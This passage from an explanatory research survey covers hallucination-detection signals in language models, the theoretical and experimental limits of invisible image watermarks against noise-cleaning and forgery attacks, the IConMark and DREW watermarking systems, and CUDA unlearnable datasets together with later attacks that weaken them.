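Entropy can be less useful for detecting errors when a model is trained to admit ignorance. According to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), such a model says "I don't know" with low entropy, just as it states a fact it has learned well. On requests for citations, the entropy signal reversed, and checking the citations required an outside search. Entropy's usefulness also varies between models. In *CrossHallu* (2026), Qwen2.5's correct answers clustered at very low entropy and its hallucinations spread higher, but other models showed much more overlap. Asking a model to reason step by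 step can also hide signs of hallucination, according to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025).

Researchers have nevertheless continued to look for better signals inside models. *D-Score* (2026) cites LLM-Check as evidence that hidden states contain useful information, and likewise computes a score from their singular values in a single run. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, a benchmark from November 2026 with more than 42,000 examples in two languages, found that newer models still detected factual errors only moderately well and were much worse at locating and correcting them. Access to outside knowledge helped only partly.

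## Marking AI images and keeping personal data out of training

A program can change thousands of pixels in an image too slightly for anyone to notice, so images seem to have more room for a hidden watermark than text does. Sadasivan helped find the limits of such watermarks and then designed one meant to be harder to remove. He also developed a hidden pattern that makes photographs hard for AI systems to learn from.

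### The limits of faint watermarks

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, studied what happens when someone adds random noise to an image and an AI model then removes it. The picture looks much the same afterwards, but a faint watermark may disappear with the noise. Their main theorem puts a lower limit on a detector's errors after this cleaning:

e₀(Fᵗ, D) + e₁(Rᵗ, D) ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱₜ · W(R, F) / (2√(2(1 − ᾱₜ))) )

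D is the detector, F is the set of watermarked images, R is the set of unmarked ones, and the superscript t means "after cleaning". The miss rate is e₀ and the false-alarm rate is e₁. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one set of images into the other. The number ᾱₜ is 1 with no noise and approaches 0 as noise increases.

If ᾱₜ is 0.5 and W is 1, the error function gives 0.383, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.617. A detector that flags 1% of unmarked images would therefore miss at least 61% of the marked ones. One that misses 10% of marked images would have to flag about 52% of the unmarked ones.

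The proof uses the same error function as the bound for streaming models. Adding noise to an image can produce a range of noisy versions. If the watermark is faint, the ranges for the marked and unmarked versions overlap, and no detector can reliably tell whether an image in the overlap was marked. Removing the noise afterwards cannot restore the lost difference.

The theorem explains only part of the damage the researchers observed. For four faint watermarks, they measured average changes of 4.19 to 7.26, which are upper limits on W. If W is 4.19 and the noise is as above, the formula guarantees a combined error of only 3.6%. The true W may be smaller, and more noise would raise the guarantee, but the experiments are the main practical evidence against these watermarks.

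In tests on 100 photographs, moderate cleaning left the four detectors with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.64, not far above guessing. The cleaned images scored 0.72 to 0.75 on a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical, so they had changed somewhat, though the abstract calls the changes minimal.

Two watermarks that alter images more, StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, kept AUROCs of about 0.97 and 0.98 after the same cleaning. A second attack, aimed at these stronger watermarks, cut Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14, so the detector usually scored unmarked images above marked ones. StegaStamp failed only when the changes were large enough that people might see them.

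Sadasivan's experiments covered deepfakes, which are convincing fake images of people, and forgery, in which an attacker tries to make real photographs register as AI-generated. Forgery attempts made all the watermarks he tested less reliable. Saberi and colleagues warned that someone could use forgery to blame a company's image generator for obscene pictures it never made.

For deepfake detectors, which look for signs of forgery instead of a watermark, the paper proves a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to noise. If a detector's answers never change when noise is added, the limit on its AUROC is the one in the theorem for text, with a quantity ψ in place of the total variation distance. ψ shrinks as the detector tolerates more noise, or as fake images become more like real ones. Sadasivan trained detectors on real and manipulated faces and found that their AUROC fell as their tolerance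 rose. However, *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) tested four detectors on 1,500 images and found that a simple defence made them much more robust against the strongest of five attacks.

### "Zero information"

Saberi and colleagues concluded that designing a robust watermark was a "challenging, but not necessarily impossible task". Feizi was more pessimistic in Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* (2023), saying that for faint watermarks "reliable methods won't be possible even in the future". The article reports that the researchers put SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, in this category, but their experiments did not include it.

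Feizi also said that unreliable watermarks give "zero information", and repeated the point to MIT Technology Review. His example was that a message with a forged White House watermark could do more harm than one with no watermark.

This is a good argument against treating a watermark as proof, but "zero information" is an overstatement. The theorem applies to images that someone has cleaned to remove the watermark. Sadasivan's later tests confirmed that a good detector can be almost perfect on images nobody has tampered with.

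### How IConMark works

If faint marks are easy to wash out, one alternative is to make the mark part of the picture. In *IConMark*, Sadasivan, Saberi and Feizi (2025) did this with ordinary objects that a person can recognise. They thanked Sadasivan's mentors from his Meta internship.

The system begins with a database of 100 concepts, such as "a brass table lamp" and "a yellow hot air balloon". ChatGPT suggested concepts, and the researchers compiled the final list by hand. The list is meant to stay private, although the paper includes this one in full as an example.

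When a user asks for a picture, a language model chooses from the database nine concepts that could plausibly appear in the background. The system adds these concepts to the request and passes it to an ordinary image generator, which needs no changes.

A model that can read images later checks a picture by answering a yes-or-no question about each of the 100 concepts. The system classifies the picture as watermarked if the number of "yes" answers passes a threshold. A person with the list of concepts can make the same check by eye.

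More concepts make the watermark easier to detect. On pictures generated from everyday captions, the AUROC rose from 0.76 with one concept to 0.97 with nine. Automatic ratings of image quality did not fall as the number of concepts increased.

But the added objects can conflict with what the user wanted. One request was for a plane flying in a clear blue sky, but the detector found a fluffy white cloud, a stone garden path and a field of sunflowers in the resulting image. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged that IConMark may not suit people with very specific requests, and called it a proof of concept.

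They also combined IConMark with StegaStamp and with TrustMark, another pixel-based watermark. The combined systems flag an image if either detector does. The table gives AUROCs averaged over two sets of prompts:

| Change to the image | StegaStamp | IConMark | IConMark + TrustMark | IConMark + StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cleaning with noise | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
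| Brightness, blur and compression | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Rotation and cropping | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Warping | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The abstract reports gains of 10.8% for IConMark alone, 14.5% when it is combined with TrustMark and 15.9% when it is combined with StegaStamp, though a later passage in the paper swaps the last two figures. These are percentage points above StegaStamp alone, the best of three baselines. IConMark's advantage comes entirely from rotation, cropping and warping, which disrupt StegaStamp's pattern but leave a hot air balloon recognisable. In the other three rows of the results table, IConMark alone does worse than StegaStamp.

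IConMark also misses many of its own images even when they haven't been altered. With false alarms limited to 1%, it detected 76% of its images made from everyday captions and only 18% of those made from a harder set of prompts. StegaStamp and TrustMark detected all of theirs in both sets. Real use would therefore probably require one of the combined versions.

### IConMark against the earlier attacks

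The main theorem of the 2023 paper does not guarantee many errors for IConMark, because adding several objects changes a picture a great deal and so makes W large. The experimental results are consistent with this, since cleaning lowered IConMark's average AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.91.

It is less clear whether IConMark withstands the second attack, which defeated Tree-Ring. Saberi and colleagues had written that a robust watermark must be hard for an ordinary classifier to recognise. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that readable concepts make IConMark resilient to adversarial attacks, but they did not test it against this one. Its detector is a multimodal model, and Sadasivan's audio study showed that an attacker can manipulate a model of that broad type.

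They did not test forgery either, where readable concepts may be a weakness. Real photographs contain lamps, clouds and sunflowers, so finding them is weaker evidence than finding a secret 100-bit code. A human examiner can confirm that the objects are present but can't tell whether a generator put them there.

### Tracing an image to its source

A watermark can also help trace an image's source. *DREW* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for owners to match an altered copy to the original in a large collection. The usual method converts each image into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match, but becomes less accurate as the collection grows.

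DREW divides the collection into random groups and gives every image in a group the same watermark key. It then reads the key from the altered copy and searches only the group with that key. Giving each of a billion images its own key would take 30 bits, which leaves little room in a 100-bit watermark for error-correcting bits. With 1,024 groups, the key needs only 10 bits, and each search covers about a million images.

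If the key is too damaged to trust, DREW searches the whole collection, as the ordinary method does. It should therefore do worse than that method only when it reads the wrong key and treats it as reliable. Saberi and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 40% for some collections and types of editing.

Another approach is to attach a record to the file. TRAILS describes how the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) system uses cryptography to log the device that made an image and the programs that edited it. Feizi said he had not studied how well such systems work. The DREW paper points out that people can easily alter or lose these records, whereas a watermark is part of the image.

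None of these approaches had solved the problem by 2026. ASU News' *ASU researcher pushes standards for AI-generated media* (2026) described the tools for verifying media as fragmented or missing. It reported that people can tell synthetic media from authentic content only about 51% of the time, and that online retailers face a surge of fraudulent returns that use AI-generated pictures as evidence. Yezhou Yang, the researcher in the article, is working on common standards.

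### CUDA and unlearnable data

Photographs that people post online can also become training data without their consent. In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) gave the example of a company that built a commercial face recognition system from more than three billion images. They proposed a fast way to turn such images into an unlearnable dataset.

CUDA stands for "Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset". A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, and the small grid of weights is called a filter. CUDA uses a secret key to generate a random filter for each class of images, then applies that filter to every image in the class, which blurs the images slightly.

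In a dataset of cats and dogs, CUDA blurs all the cats with one filter and all the dogs with another. A network could learn to recognize ears and snouts, but the type of blur is simpler to learn and gives the right answer for every training image. The network therefore learns little else, and it classifies ordinary photographs poorly because they lack that blur.

Sadasivan and colleagues analysed a simple version of this with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The clean data in each class follow the normal distribution N(yμ, I), so the classes are centred at μ and −μ. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of μᵀx and has an accuracy of Φ(‖μ‖), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If ‖μ‖ is 1, for example, the accuracy is 84%.

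Filtering multiplies each point by a matrix A_y that depends on its class. The clouds become N(yA_yμ, A_y²), so they now differ in shape as well as position. The best boundary between them is generally curved:

xᵀAx + bᵀx + c = 0, where A = A₋₁⁻² − A₁⁻²

This boundary suits the filtered data but not the clean data. If both classes have the same filter, A and c are zero and the boundary is flat again. By the theorem, for any nonzero μ and any allowed filter for one class, some filter for the other class makes the classifier less accurate on clean data. The drop in accuracy could be small, so the evidence for a large effect comes from experiments with real images.

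Those experiments used three standard collections. The table shows accuracy on clean test images for a network called ResNet-18:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 94.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| CUDA images | 18.5% | 12.7% | 9.0% |
| CUDA images, with adversarial training | 44.4% | 34.3% | 38.7% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other datasets. When the researchers blurred all of CIFAR-10 with a single filter, accuracy was still 90.5%, so blur alone does not explain the drop in accuracy. The network trained on CUDA images scored 99.9% on test images with the matching filters and 2.5% when the filters were swapped between classes, which is strong evidence that it had learned the filters.

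CUDA is also fast because it does not need to train a model. It took 10.8 seconds to protect CIFAR-10, while REM, an earlier method designed to withstand adversarial training, took 22.6 hours.

### Whether the protection lasts

In the 2023 paper, the team tested CUDA against defences they had designed to break it, and found it robust. Outside researchers had more success against it. In *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a detector that recognised images protected this way with more than 85% accuracy. Their method for making the images usable for training again beat existing methods by 19 to 45 percentage points on the two CIFAR datasets.

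Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) found in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* that simple image processing undid much of the protection. Accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on CIFAR-10, from 17% to 53% on CIFAR-100 and from 3% to 43% on ImageNet-100. All three results remained well below those for clean data, but the CIFAR-10 accuracy is high enough to make the images valuable to a company that collects them.

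Both researchers were also at Maryland. In his thesis the following year, Sadasivan repeated that CUDA is robust "to even adaptive defenses designed specifically to break it". That fairly described the team's own tests in 2023, but the later results contradict it as a general claim.

Another difficulty is that developers often start from a model already trained on other images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, used such models to test six other methods of making data unlearnable. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 23% to 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84% when it learned from clean images. Their new method, BAIT, reduced this to 14%. They left CUDA out of their main comparison, but the 2023 paper had already reported a similar weakness: pretraining the network raised accuracy from 18% to 42%.

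Researchers also disagree about what "unlearnable" should mean. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) points out that a model with low accuracy may still have learned useful features, for example if it consistently mistakes one class for another. It favors testing whether protected images improve a model that is also trained on clean ones. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) proposes a new measure, "unlearnable distance", for comparing unlearnable datasets.

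CUDA does fairly well at keeping protected images from improving a model, at least with ordinary training. When 60% of CIFAR-10 was protected, a network trained on everything scored 89.9%, and one trained only on the clean 40% scored 89.8%. The protected images added almost nothing, but the clean ones were enough to train a good model. CUDA can therefore make some people's pictures less useful without stopping a company from building the system they object to.

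Some newer methods aim to do more damage to a model's performance. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on a clean half of the data scored 91.2%, but adding a protected half cut this to 69.7%. A developer who noticed this drop would have a reason to leave the protected images out, as their owners wanted.
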